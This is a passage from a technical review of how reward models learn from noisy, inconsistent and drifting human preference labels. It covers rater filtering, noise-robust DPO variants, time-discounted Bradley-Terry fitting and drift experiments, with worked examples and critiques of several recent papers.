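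PluriHarms has only one rating per person per prompt, so it can't separate the two sources of variation. But it offers indirect evidence that something about each rater is stable across prompts. Li and colleagues found that models predicted harm ratings significantly better when fitted to the individual rater. If most ratings were non-attitudes, a person's other ratings would do little to improve prediction. However, a habit of using only the top of the scale would also improve it.

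Pooling enough people can average out individual wavering, but not a bias they share. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a study of people's preferences about advertisements placed in AI answers, repeatedly split its data into random halves, estimated preferences from each, and found a reliability of 0.97 or higher. But both halves had judged the same wording on the same screen, so any bias from the wording or the screen would appear in both. Similarly, adding raters would give a more precise estimate of a 15-point shift caused by the phrasing of a question about reactors, but would not remove the shift.

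### What removing inconsistent raters does

To find out whether inconsistency changes the overall verdict, Ghafouri and colleagues needed a score for each PluriHarms rater. They used three language models to sort the prompts into 36 themes, such as self-harm and privacy, and kept a label only where all three agreed. For each theme in which someone had rated at least five prompts, they calculated

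inconsistency ratio = variance of the person's ratings within the theme / variance expected from the same number of that person's ratings picked at random

They interpret a ratio well below 1 as a sign of structured preferences and a ratio near 1 as a sign of weak or absent ones. But no question is repeated here, and PluriHarms deliberately includes prompts that range from benign to harmful. Suppose one rater gives 90 to every request that mentions self-harm, including a worried parent's question about warning signs, and 10 to every request about money. Her ratio is close to 0. Another rater reads each request and gives 10 to the harmless ones and 90 to the dangerous ones, whatever the topic. If each theme has a similar mix of harmless and dangerous requests, his ratio is about 1, as it would be if he clicked at random. The filter would therefore remove him and keep the first rater, even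 though he is the one judging requests by their content.

Raters with lower ratios gave higher harm scores, with a correlation of −0.65, and the paper concludes that inconsistent raters are more permissive. The measure itself may produce part of that correlation. A strict rater scores nearly everything in a harm theme highly, so their scores vary less within the theme than those of a lenient rater, who gives high scores only to the worst requests.

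The headline numbers also need correcting. The 13.2 points are the gap between the more and the less consistent halves of the raters, so removing one half would move the overall mean by only about 6.6 points. To reach a verdict, Li and colleagues repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and took the majority, with 50 as the dividing line. Drawing only from the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%), and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. The published 18.6% may combine these two comparisons, which total 28 prompts, or 18.7%. The researchers deliberately chose mostly borderline prompts, on which a majority of five can easily change, so some verdicts would also flip with a randomly chosen half of the raters. The paper doesn't report that comparison.

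Ghafouri and colleagues also found that the inconsistency ratio varied more than four times as much between themes as between raters, and that age, education, politics and personality barely predicted it. They conclude that inconsistency isn't reducible to "bad annotators". If they are right, that is a reason not to filter out raters at all, even those with the highest scores.

### Whether to filter

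There is still a good case for some screening. A person who gives 91 to a reply that only repeats the question probably hasn't read it, and leaving that score out loses nothing about human values. Checking is also cheap. In one of Ghafouri and colleagues' examples, repeating 5% of items adds $250 to a $5,000 labelling budget.

They suggest at least 15 to 20 repeated items per rater, but this is too few to separate raters of similar consistency. Someone who repeats their choice 80% of the time will usually score between 65% and 95% on 20 repeats. The mix of questions matters even more. A rater whose repeats are close calls will look less consistent than one whose repeats are easy. In the kidney-allocation studies, the steadiest participants tended to rely on one or two features, so a strict cut-off on hard questions could remove people who were weighing several considerations and keep those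 with a crude rule.

Dropping the shaky judgements instead of the people also loses a lot of data. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* kept only the "much better" verdicts, which removed more than half of the data and left 291 of 673 clear choices. Its model predicted 72.8% of those 291 correctly, close to the 74% rate at which participants repeated such choices themselves.

Ghafouri and colleagues would exclude only answers with no preference behind them, since a choice that varies can still carry a weak preference. For the remaining answers, they suggest multiplying the training penalty for mispredicting a person's choice by that person's reliability score, so a rater with a score of 0.5 would count half as much as one with a score of 1. They reject noise-robust training as a substitute because it can't distinguish an answer with no preference behind it from one that depends on the wording.

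Repeated items alone can't separate non-attitudes from constructed preferences either, as they acknowledge, and a reliability score built from repeats would give less weight to both. A better idea, from their guidance on setting thresholds, is to measure how much attentive people vary on items where one answer is clearly right. A developer could remove raters who contradict themselves on those items and keep the variation on hard questions as evidence of how close the choice is. They also recommend an "unsure" button, which would keep some non-attitudes out of the data. But they leave open whether any such filtering or weighting produces a better reward model.

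## What statistics can recover from noisy and drifting judgements

A developer can keep all the judgements and account for their unreliability in the statistical model, instead of removing the unreliable ones. This works well for random slips and less well for drift. It doesn't work for a systematic lapse that looks like drift, unless the developer has information beyond the record of choices.

### Random flips weaken the scores

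In the first section's example, the warm answer to the nervous speaker scores 1.5 higher than the blunt one, so labellers pick it 82% of the time. Suppose that 15% of labels now come out reversed through misclicks and misread lines, whichever answer the labeller meant to choose. The warm answer then wins in the dataset when a labeller meant to pick it and the label stayed as it was, or when a labeller meant to pick the blunt answer and the label flipped:

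observed share = (1 − ε) × p + ε × (1 − p)

Here p is the share without flips and ε is the flip rate. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) builds its method on this formula. With p at 0.82 and ε at 0.15, the observed share is 0.72, which a Bradley-Terry model fits with a gap of about 0.96. The warm answer is still ahead, but the preference looks about a third weaker than it is. Collecting more labels makes the developer more certain of 0.96 without correcting the error.

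Large gaps shrink the most. A gap close to zero loses 30% of its size, while a gap of 3 falls by half, to 1.5. No estimated gap can exceed 1.73, because even an answer that everyone prefers wins only 85% of the recorded comparisons. The estimates therefore most understate the preferences people agree on most strongly, such as the preference for a reply that doesn't help a user hurt someone.

The size of a gap matters because training trades off the score against a penalty for moving away from the starting model. If the starting model is equally likely to give either answer and β is 1, the trained model will give the warm answer 4.5 times as often as the blunt one with the true gap, but only 2.6 times as often with the shrunken gap. A developer can partly compensate by choosing a smaller β, but that won't undo the extra shrinkage of large gaps. Xu and colleagues cite earlier work in which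 a 10% rise in the flip rate cut the trained model's win rate by as much as 30%.

Noisy judgements preserve the ranking of answers better than the gaps between their scores, even with many answers. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that if every pair of answers is equally likely to be compared, a Bradley-Terry model ranks answers by their Borda count, the average probability that an answer beats each of the others. If noise flips judgements at the same rate for every pair, and that rate is below one half, each answer's average moves towards 50% by the same factor, so the ranking doesn't change.

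### When the ranking fails too

That protection depends on the flip rate being the same for every pair. Suppose a model has written three answers to one question: a thorough one, a short one that is nearly as good, and a padded one that is long and poor. Without labelling errors, the thorough answer would beat the short one 55% of the time and the padded one 83%, and the short answer would beat the padded one 80%. Labellers find the thorough and padded answers tiring to compare because both are long, and they mistakenly reverse 40% of their labels for that pair. They make no other mistakes.

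The thorough answer's win rate against the padded one drops to 57%, and its average over both opponents is now 56%. The short answer averages 63%, so the fitted model ranks it first, even though no flip rate exceeds one half and the thorough answer still beats each of the others in most comparisons. Xu and colleagues expect errors of this kind because longer responses demand more effort from the labeller.

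At a flip rate of one half, every pair splits evenly and the labels carry no information. Above one half, the fitted order reverses. This can happen if, for instance, a badly worded instruction leads most labellers to mark the worse answer. With a flip rate of 60%, the warm answer would win only 44% of comparisons and its fitted gap would be about −0.26. The same 44% would arise if labellers truly preferred the blunt answer 82% of the time and 40% of labels flipped. In general, a flip rate of ε with a true share of p fits the labels as well as a flip rate of 1 − ε with a true share of 1 − p, so a developer has to assume that people are right more often than wrong.

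### What noise-robust losses assume

Several variants of direct preference optimisation (DPO) try to correct for flips by adjusting how much each label changes the model. In the table, p is the probability the model currently gives to the recorded choice, and the weights come from Xu and colleagues. The last column follows from these weights for the gap of 1.5 with 15% flips, assuming unlimited labels and the correct flip rate.

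| Method | Weight on a label | Flip rate | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1 − p | Ignored | 0.96 |
| cDPO | 1 − p − ε | Same for every pair | 0.64 |
| rDPO | 1 − p + ε / (1 − 2ε) | Same for every pair | 1.50 |
| FA-DPO, by Xu and colleagues | (1 − p) × (1 − 2ε)p / ((1 − 2ε)p + ε) | Estimated for each pair | 1.50 |

cDPO makes the shrinkage worse, but it has another use. If a pair has only one label, ordinary DPO keeps pushing the model towards complete certainty about it, while cDPO stops at a probability of 1 − ε.

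rDPO recovers the true gap, but only if the developer supplies the right flip rate. With the 72% from the example, a developer who assumes 5% flips gets a gap of 1.08, and one who assumes 25% gets 2.84. The labels for this one pair can't show which is right, because 72% is also what a gap of 0.96 and no flips would produce. Even with the right rate, the developer needs about 2.7 times as many labels as before to estimate the gap equally precisely.

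Xu and colleagues estimate a flip rate for each pair from the length of the answers, their probability under the language model, and the gap between their current scores. Their method alternates between updating these estimates and updating the language model. If a pair's estimated flip rate is above one half, the method trains the model towards the opposite of the recorded choice. They claim that this recovers what the model would have learned from clean labels, provided the estimated flip rates are accurate.

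However, the estimates partly depend on the model they are supposed to correct. When a label contradicts a confident model and the estimated flip rate is well above zero, the label gets little weight. That is sensible if the label was a misclick, but it discounts a real preference if the label came from someone with an unusual view. Xu and colleagues assume that people first form a true preference and that outside factors, such as distraction or tampering, then corrupt some of the labels. Much of the instability in the kidney-allocation studies doesn't fit this assumption, since people spent longer on the answers that departed from their usual choice.

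### Giving scores a date

Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, use a dated version of the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians had earlier applied to sports tournaments:

P(A preferred to B at time t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d(t))), where d(t) = r(x, A, t) − r(x, B, t)

They don't try to reconstruct the whole history of the scores. They estimate only the present ones, and they do this by giving less weight to old labels:

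total penalty = sum over all comparisons of γ^age × (−log of the probability that the present scores give to the recorded choice)

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and a label from the most recent period has age 0. If γ is 0.95, a label 14 periods old counts about half as much as a new one, and one 60 periods old about a twentieth as much. As γ approaches 1, the formula approaches the ordinary one. Son and colleagues apply the same weights to DPO.

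Suppose people prefer A to B with a gap of +1 for 80 periods, then prefer B with a gap of −1 for 20, and every period has the same number of labels. A wins 73% of comparisons in the first stretch and 27% in the second. The next table shows what a developer would estimate at the end. Its last column gives the number of equally weighted periods that would be about as informative as the weighted data, calculated as the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights.

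| Weighting | Weight on the last 20 periods | Fitted gap | Effective periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| All labels equal | 20% | +0.57 | 100 |
| γ = 0.99 | 29% | +0.40 | 92 |
| γ = 0.95 | 65% | −0.27 | 39 |
| γ = 0.90 | 88% | −0.73 | 19 |
| Last 20 periods only | 100% | −1.00 | 20 |

Pooling gives the wrong sign for the current gap. Discounting with γ = 0.95 gives the right sign, but the estimated gap is still far from −1, and the developer loses the equivalent of 61 periods of data. The discounted estimate would have changed sign 14 periods after the switch, and the pooled estimate after 81.

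The last row beats γ = 0.90 on both counts, but only a developer who knew the date of the switch could have chosen it. Discounting doesn't require knowing the date, and it can follow both gradual and sudden changes. Son and colleagues also tested the method on language models, with drift they had built into the data.

### What the guarantee costs

Son and colleagues also prove a limit on how badly the method can do. They measure regret, which is the difference in average present-day reward between the best available policy and the trained one. With high probability, and leaving out constants and logarithmic factors,

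regret ≤ d × √B × n^(−1/4)

where n is the number of comparisons, d is the number of features that describe an answer, and B is the drift budget. This budget is an upper limit on the total distance that the true weights on those features move over the whole record. Without drift, standard methods achieve n^(−1/2).

The difference arises because discounting makes less use of older labels. In the proof, the error in the estimated weights still shrinks roughly as n^(−1/2), but it is multiplied by √(T(1 − γ)), where T is the number of periods. The method effectively uses about the last 1/(1 − γ) periods, so T(1 − γ) is roughly how many times longer the full record is than the part in use. With 100 periods and γ at 0.95, T(1 − γ) is 5. The best γ rises towards 1 as the record grows, but so slowly that √(T(1 − γ)) still grows as n^(1/4).

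The proof assumes that the policy is log-linear, meaning that an answer's probability is proportional to the exponential of a weighted sum of fixed features. A language model whose internal representations change during training doesn't meet this condition. The features of the starting model's answers also have to vary in every possible direction, and the number of comparisons from each period has to stay between two fixed limits. Finally, the developer has to know the drift budget, because the proof sets γ to 1 − √(B/(dT)). This is awkward because someone who knew how far preferences had moved would already know a good deal about what they are now.

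If the drift budget stays fixed, halving the bound takes 16 times as much data, because 16^(−1/4) is one half. Without drift, it would take four times as much. Hiring 16 times as many labellers this month wouldn't be enough, because the assumptions cap the number of comparisons per period. The extra data has to come from 16 times as many periods. A developer with two years of labels would need 32 years of labels, and preferences could drift no more in total over those 32 years than they did in the first two.

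People's preferences are unlikely to meet this condition. If they drift at a steady pace, B grows in proportion to T and the bound rises as T^(1/4). The theorem then doesn't guarantee that more data will help, although the method won't necessarily get worse with time, since an upper bound can be loose.

The theorem also needs a condition that Son and colleagues don't state. If all the drift occurs between the last labelled period and the present, no label reflects it. As the earlier record gets longer, the bound then shrinks to zero while the error stays the same. The proof goes wrong where it averages the effect of a change over all periods, which is safe when drift is spread out but not when it comes at the end. Discounting can reduce the influence of old preferences, but it can't supply evidence about a change that people's judgements don't yet show.

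### The same record with a different history

Suppose instead that nobody's preferences changed in the example. A is the longer answer, and for the last 20 periods the labelling company doubled its quotas, so tired labellers picked the shorter answer. Or suppose B was written in a style that was briefly in fashion and that people would soon find irritating. A still wins 73% of comparisons for 80 periods and 27% for the last 20. Pooling still gives +0.57 and discounting at 0.95 still gives −0.27, but now the pooled estimate has the right sign. The developer should have ignored the last 20 periods and reported +1.

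Random clicking by tired labellers cannot alone explain A's 27% share, because it would have lowered the share no further than 50%. Something must systematically favour B, but that could be a new preference or a new bias.

So the choice of γ isn't purely technical, as Son and colleagues acknowledge when they write that they treat present preferences as the most important. They also suggest that the method could target another date by discounting labels on both sides of it. If we centre the weights on period 40, with γ still at 0.95, the same labels give a gap of +0.90. Somebody has to choose the date, and the method can then estimate what people preferred around it if there are enough labels.

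*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that the difficulty is general. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into behaviour and contains all the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour. They generously assume that the observer can already predict this behaviour perfectly, so more observation would add nothing, and ask what the observer can conclude about the reward function.

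Without further assumptions, an observer can infer nothing about a person's reward function from her behaviour. Any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, because a planner can be defined to produce that behaviour whatever the reward is. Someone who always picks the warm answer may want warm answers and choose competently, want blunt answers and get every choice backwards, or want nothing and pick warm answers out of habit.

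The usual remedy is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward, and find that this doesn't help. Reversing both the planner and the reward takes hardly any extra code, so "wants warm answers and chooses well" is about as simple as "wants blunt answers and chooses badly". The ambiguity between flip rates of 40% and 60% is a small example of this problem. Some of the simplest explanations are also absurd, such as one in which every act is exactly what the person wanted. A realistic account probably needs a longer program, because it has to specify how strong each bias is and when it applies.

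Armstrong and Mindermann prove the first two of these claims about simplicity only for programming languages that can express a few basic operations briefly. They offer the third as a conjecture, supported by qualitative arguments. They also note that people constantly judge what others want and where they went wrong, and often agree. They take this as evidence that people share some beliefs that can't come from observation alone, about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They call these beliefs normative assumptions.

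Reward modelling therefore works only because it assumes that people choose the better answer more often than not. This rules out a labeller who gets everything backwards. It doesn't settle whether the last 20 periods were a change of preference or a lapse, because the assumption may have failed in those periods. Asking the labellers wouldn't fully settle it either, because, as Armstrong and Mindermann point out, people's assessments of their own values and rationality also vary, sometimes with something as trivial as the order of the questions.

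### Averaging over what the record leaves out

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a judgement but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the date of the comparison. The judge's identity, instructions and mood are also hidden context. A reward model averages over all of these by Borda count.

This can differ greatly from averaging how much people care. In their main example, a company trains a chatbot to advise students applying to college. Most of its users are well off and would slightly prefer not to read about a grant for low-income students, while a minority badly need the information. Suppose 80% of users lose one point of benefit from seeing it and 20% gain twenty. Showing it then helps users by 3.2 points on average, but it loses four out of five comparisons. If the minority gained only two points, showing it would do slightly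 more harm than good, yet the comparisons would come out the same.

They prove that no fixed procedure for turning comparisons into scores can always rank answers by their average benefit, even with unlimited comparisons. The same applies if two stretches of time replace the two groups of students. In the earlier example, a developer who averaged over all 100 periods, believing that no period deserves special authority, still couldn't tell from choices alone whether people cared more in the first 80 or the last 20. A Bradley-Terry model infers a strong preference from consistent choices, but this works only if people's random wavering is equally large throughout.

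The fitted scores do rank answers by average benefit in one important case, when hidden context adds an independent random amount to each answer's value, always drawn from the same well-behaved distribution. Passing moods might meet this condition, but fatigue that favours every short answer doesn't.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also offer a way to detect hidden context. Their model gives each answer a distribution of scores instead of a single score, and the distribution is wide where judgements conflict in ways that the text doesn't explain. They calculate what share of the variation in scores the text accounts for. They tested this on a dataset from the AI company Anthropic, in which some labellers had chosen the more helpful reply and others the less harmful one. In one version of the model, the share was 0.89 for the helpfulness labels alone, 0.77 for the harmlessness labels and 0.53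 for the two together. In another version, the shares were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Both versions detected the mixture without access to the labellers' instructions, since the share was lowest for the combined labels. But the figures differ so much between versions that a single figure means little without a comparison.

A low share shows that something is missing, but not whether it is a date, a disagreement or a mistake. A developer can still respond to this warning by giving each answer a score from near the bottom of its distribution. Siththaranjan and colleagues tried this on pairs of replies to prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful reply higher in 25% of pairs. The more successful of their two cautious models did so in 13%, but accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%. Caution suited these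 cases because refusing was the safe choice, whereas neither A nor B in the earlier example is obviously the safe answer.

### Information that can separate errors from changes

A developer can learn more from evaluators' judgements by modelling what they believed when they made them. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, start from an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching on video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, because from the camera's angle the hand seemed to be holding it. Standard training rewards the hand for hovering there. But if the developer knows that the evaluator believed the hand had grasped the ball, they can treat the same approval as evidence that grasping is good.

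In their model, an evaluator's score is a sum over features of the behaviour:

score = sum over features of (how strongly the evaluator believes the feature is present × how much the evaluator values it)

If the developer knows the scores and the beliefs, only the values are unknown, and each judgement supplies one equation. These equations may not be enough to determine each value separately. For example, if an evaluator always believes that a grasp is either both firm and smooth or neither, the developer can learn only the combined value of firmness and smoothness. Lang and Forré show that the ambiguity disappears if the evaluator's beliefs about the observed cases vary enough to cover every combination of features that can really occur.

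This could resolve one version of the 80/20 example. If tired labellers skimmed the longer answer and mistook it for padding, a belief model would record that they dislike padding and leave A's standing unchanged. If they read both answers properly and had come to prefer brevity, the model would record a changed preference. Whether that change should alter the standard is a moral question that cannot be settled with a belief model.

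However, the method requires the developer to know which features the evaluator cares about, how strongly each is present in the behaviour, and what the evaluator believed. Lang and Forré concede that nobody can specify all this precisely. They prove that a less exact model will do if it can represent everything the true one can, and they offer a preliminary proposal for building one from the internal representations of large AI models. The paper is theoretical, and its main theory assumes that evaluators give exact scores rather than choose between two options.

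Response times are much easier to collect. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (Sun, Xu and Wei, 2026) uses them to measure how strong a preference is, on the theory that people decide quickly when they clearly prefer one option and slowly when the choice is close. Sun, Xu and Wei wanted a model that could infer a new person's preferences from a few examples without retraining. They prove that a simple one-layer version, given only choices, will mispredict some people's preferences no matter how many examples it is given, and report that adding response times removes the error.

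They interpret this as a fundamental limit of binary choices, but their theorem doesn't go that far. If a person's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model and the examples vary in every relevant feature, an ordinary statistical fit to enough examples recovers that person's scores. The failure occurs because the simple model processes the examples in a fixed way. Response times are more useful when a developer doubts the Bradley-Terry assumption, because they provide a second measure of how strong a preference is, one that doesn't depend on how consistently people choose.

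But response times are also ambiguous, because a quick answer may mean that the choice was easy or that the labeller had stopped reading. If tired labellers rushed through the last 20 periods, their response times would suggest that they strongly preferred B.

Questions with a clearly right answer, which Ghafouri and colleagues recommend for setting thresholds, could help show whether the switch to B is a lapse. If a developer mixes them in throughout and labellers start failing them in period 81, the switch is probably a lapse, and the developer has grounds for giving those labels less weight. If labellers keep passing, carelessness is less likely, although someone can answer easy questions accurately while taking shortcuts on hard ones. A fad would not affect these results, because people following it are paying full attention.

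## Training experiments with preferences that are made to drift

A developer who decides that people's current preferences should count most still needs a method for finding them. To test such a method properly, researchers have to know the true preferences at every date. Real datasets don't include these, so researchers build the drift into the data.

### Three kinds of built-in drift

Son and colleagues trained Llama-2-7b, a small language model from Meta, on comparisons spread over 100 time steps, then tested it on preferences at step 101. They compared their discounted version of DPO with ordinary DPO, which gives old and new labels the same weight. Accuracy in these tests is the share of answer pairs the model ranks correctly. It doesn't measure the quality of the text the model writes.

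The first kind of drift came from surveys in which people in different countries answered the same questions about global issues. The labels followed American opinion for the first third of the training steps, moved gradually to German, Japanese or Brazilian opinion during the middle third, and stayed there for the final third. The researchers kept only answers whose popularity differed by at least 20 percentage points between the two countries, and tested the models on new questions.

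For the second kind, two existing reward models labelled the data. PairRM chose the better answer in each pair until step 51, 66 or 81, and ArmoRM chose from then on. The researchers also varied the share of pairs on which the two models disagreed, from half to all. With the switch at step 81 and disagreement on every pair, the experiment tests the previous section's 80/20 example on a language model, using 10,000 comparisons.

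The third kind moved from helpfulness to safety. ArmoRM scores these qualities separately, and they can conflict, as when someone asks how best to rob a store. In one version, the labels followed the helpfulness score up to a certain step and the safety score after it. In the gradual version, helpfulness alone decided the labels for the first third, safety counted for more and more during the middle third, and safety alone decided at the end. (The paper's printed formula swaps the two weights in the middle third. Taken literally, it would make preferences jump to safety, slide back to helpfulness and then jump to safety again.)

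### What discounting gained

On survey opinion, discounting gave accuracies above 60%, while methods that ignore dates reached about 55%. Both figures are low, perhaps partly because the labels were drawn at random from each country's proportions, so even a model that knew those proportions couldn't always predict the labels. Son and colleagues also tried adding the time step to each prompt so that the model could learn the trend itself. This hardly helped, possibly because step 101 never appeared in training.

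When preferences switched suddenly, discounting helped most if the switch came late and affected most of the pairs. In those cases, its lead in accuracy over the undiscounted methods reached 20 percentage points. But Son and colleagues describe its accuracy across the experiments with two labellers only as staying above 50%, the level expected by chance, so a large lead in the hardest cases doesn't mean that the model had learned the new preferences well. When preferences shifted gradually from helpfulness to safety, the lead was more than 10 points.

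Discounting did no measurable harm when there was no drift, or when a switch affected 70% of pairs or fewer. This is a little surprising, since a discount factor of 0.95 leaves the equivalent of 39 of the 100 steps, or about 3,900 of the 10,000 comparisons. That was evidently enough here, but the labels came from a reward model, which always labels the same pair the same way. People are less consistent, so a developer using human labellers needs more data to average out the inconsistency, and discarding the equivalent of 61 steps could do more harm.

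For the sudden switches from helpfulness to safety, the researchers also helped the method by calculating the discount factor from the date of the switch, which a developer wouldn't normally know. A switch at step 81 gives a factor of about 0.76, so labels from before the switch carry less than a hundredth of the weight of the newest ones. The other two experiments used 0.95. The researchers' simulation with artificial data suggests that the exact value may not matter much, since accuracy stayed above 80% for every factor from 0.5 to 0.97. But preferences in that simulation stayed fixed for the last 34 steps, which made it safe to discount old labels quickly.

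### Other ways of keeping up

Sliding windows and discounting determine which labels to retrain on and how much each counts. Other methods keep the language model fixed and update something smaller, or update nothing.

| Method | What the developer updates | What the developer needs to know about the drift |
|---|---|---|
| Full retraining on all labels | The reward model or language model | Nothing, but old labels count as much as new ones |
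| Sliding window | The same, using recent labels only | How far back the labels still reflect current preferences |
| Discounting | The same, with less weight on old labels | Roughly how fast preferences change |
| Selective forgetting | A small model that chooses between replies | Nothing in advance, but the method treats surprising ratings as possible signs of change |
| Inference from examples | Only the examples in the model's input | Which examples are current |

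Son and colleagues tried sliding windows only in their simulation. A window of 33 steps, which covers almost exactly the period after the drift ended, did about as well as discounting but took longer to train. A window of 10 steps reached similar accuracy even more slowly. Windows longer than 33 steps did worse because they included labels from before or during the change.

In *PEARL*, Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy (2026) object that both methods forget everything at the same rate. A user who switches from wanting concise answers to wanting detailed ones still wants accurate answers, so a system should keep what it has learned about accuracy. They train a network of about 100,000 parameters to choose the reply, out of four, that a particular user will rate highest. The user then rates only that reply.

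This makes drift harder to follow than in the experiments with Llama, where the labels covered both answers in every pair. If the system always shows its predicted favourite and the user's tastes change, a low rating reveals that the favourite has fallen, but not which reply has replaced it. The system therefore has to show some replies that it is unsure about. It chooses the reply with the highest value of

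predicted rating + 4 × user's recent prediction error × uncertainty about the reply

In standard methods of this kind, uncertainty about a type of reply only falls as ratings come in. PEARL raises it when its error in predicting a user's rating is larger than its recent average error for that user. It does this only for replies with features similar to the one just rated. The recent average gives 70% of its weight to the latest error, so PEARL reacts after a single surprising rating.

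Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy tested this on PRISM, the dataset of people's scores for model replies that Ghafouri and colleagues audited. After initial training, they inverted every score from some users, so that a 90 became an 11 and a user's favourite reply became the lowest-rated. The table gives the average rating of the chosen replies, rescaled from 0 to 1, after ten passes through the data. Always choosing the best reply would have given 0.875.

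| Users inverted | PEARL | PEARL without selective forgetting | Always the predicted favourite | Never updated | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.681 | – | 0.684 | 0.664 | 0.554 |
| 25% | 0.651 | 0.649 | 0.631 | 0.604 | 0.548 |
| 50% | 0.641 | 0.616 | 0.601 | 0.541 | 0.542 |
| 75% | 0.667 | 0.640 | 0.621 | 0.480 | 0.537 |

The best argument for keeping up with change is that the model that was never updated chose worse replies than chance when three quarters of users had reversed their preferences. When half had reversed them, sliding windows barely beat chance, scoring 0.544 to 0.560 depending on their length. Discounting all of the system's certainty at the same rate matched the version of PEARL without selective forgetting, while a stronger discount scored 0.06 below full PEARL.

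However, the ten passes repeated the same interactions, fewer than three per user on average. Real users rarely ask the same question ten times so that a system can try different replies. After one pass, PEARL had a clear lead over always showing the favourite only when three quarters of the users were inverted, by 4.7 points. With half inverted, it led by 0.4 points, which could easily be chance, and with a quarter inverted, it was 1.3 points behind.

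The test also doesn't match the argument for selective forgetting, which concerns a user who now wants detail but still cares about accuracy. The inverted users changed in every respect. Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy found that prediction errors after the inversion were larger for users who had said they cared strongly about helpfulness, fluency or factuality, with no such pattern for creativity. They take this as a sign that only some of what the model had learned was out of date. But the correlations are weak, at most about 0.23, and the researchers had reversed all of these users' ratings. PEARL also retrains its network on at most the latest 2,000 ratings, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of selective forgetting from the effect of this window.

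Sun and colleagues' model needs no retraining because it predicts a new person's choices from a few earlier ones. To follow a change in preference, a developer would only need to replace the old examples with recent ones. In simulations with GPT-2, accuracy fell from 92.5% for people like those in the training data to 69.4% for people of a different kind. When the examples included response times, it fell only from 90.5% to 87.5%.

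They also used data from 42 people who chose between pairs of lotteries, each offering an even chance of one of two foods. With 16 examples from new people, the model predicted 63.1% of choices correctly without response times and 70.5% with them. With only four examples, the figures were 58.1% and 60.5%. The model had each person's own ratings of the foods as input, so it only had to infer from the examples how people combined those tastes in a risky choice. The experiment also tested new people rather than people who had changed their minds. Someone whose preferences were changing would provide a mixture of old and new choices, and the developer would have to decide which to show the model.

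### Instability that comes from the reward model

A reward model can start making errors even if nobody's preferences have changed. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, trained reward models on one preference dataset and tested them on others meant to capture the same quality, either helpfulness or harmlessness. They mainly wanted to know whether a large model can learn well from a smaller one's labels. They trained a small reward model on a dataset's original labels, had it label more pairs, and trained an 8-billion-parameter model on those pairs.

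On the dataset used for training, these large models scored about 1 point lower, on average, than a model of that size did with the original labels. On the other datasets, the shortfall was 6.4 points. The small model's labels accounted for only about 1.2 of those points, and the other 5.2 remained even with the original labels. The researchers then added a penalty that kept the large model's internal representations close to their starting point, which reduced the average shortfall on other datasets to about 5.5 points.

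Le and colleagues note that the datasets differ in prompts, answer style, annotator instructions and standards for a good answer all at once, so their study can't show how much each difference contributes. It also doesn't measure drift over time. But a developer who compares last year's labels with this year's may face the same problem. If a reward model loses five points of accuracy on new comparisons, people's preferences may have changed, or the company may have hired a different labelling firm and started collecting longer answers.

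Small changes in wording can also reverse a reward model's ranking of two answers. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) identified the words that most affected an answer's score and prompted GPT-4o to reword the answers there without changing their meaning, repeating this until the reward model's ranking reversed. In one example, a user says they feel better when drunk. The reward model first scored a reply suggesting breathing exercises above one saying it was glad the user enjoyed drinking. After the rewording, it scored the second reply higher.

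The researchers searched for rewordings that would cause a reversal, so their examples show that reversals occur but not how common they are in ordinary text. A rewording is suitable only if it leaves people's ranking unchanged, which only people can confirm. The reworded version of the better reply begins with "Wow", which some readers might dislike. But where people's ranking does stay the same, the instability must come from the reward model, since neither the model nor the judgements it learned from changed between the two scorings.

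A developer who mistook such a reversal for drift might discard good labels and retrain on newer preferences, which would be the wrong remedy. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* instead proposes finding and suppressing the internal features that the rewordings activate, and reports far fewer wrong verdicts without retraining.

Son and colleagues simulated a change in preferences by switching from PairRM to ArmoRM. Both models are meant to approximate human judgement, but they may disagree because one of them has misjudged what people want. Some of the simulated change may therefore come from differences in the models' errors.

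### Grading against the newest preference

In the experiments with built-in drift, the researchers chose how preferences would change and then graded each method against the final preferences. Son and colleagues, for example, created drift in the survey data by placing German opinion after American opinion, though no American had changed their mind. If they had reversed the order, American opinion would have been the correct answer, and a model that still matched German opinion would have been out of date.

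The results can reverse depending on which labels count as correct. On test pairs where PairRM and ArmoRM always disagree, a model that is 60% accurate by ArmoRM's labels is 40% accurate by PairRM's. A 20-point lead for discounting would become a 20-point deficit if the earlier labels were the correct ones.

PEARL's test has the same problem. Suppose that half the users had kept their tastes but started reading the scale upside down, taking 1 as the best score. Their ratings would be identical to the ones Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy created by inverting the data. The system would learn to show these users the replies they liked least, and by the experiment's measure this would be a successful recovery. Mistakes in individual ratings could also cause false alarms, but these probably do little harm overall, because PEARL did almost as well as the simpler method when the researchers left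 all the ratings as they were.

The preferences had also stopped changing before most of these tests. In the language-model experiments, they stayed fixed for at least the last 20 steps and were the same at step 101. Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy inverted the ratings once, and in a slower version they completed the change after three of the ten passes. These experiments are good evidence that a system can learn changed preferences if they then stay fixed for a while, but weaker evidence about preferences that keep changing after training ends, when the developer has no new labels.

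A harder test would mix real changes in preference with lapses, and would penalise a method for following the lapses. To pass, a method would need evidence beyond the choices and their dates.

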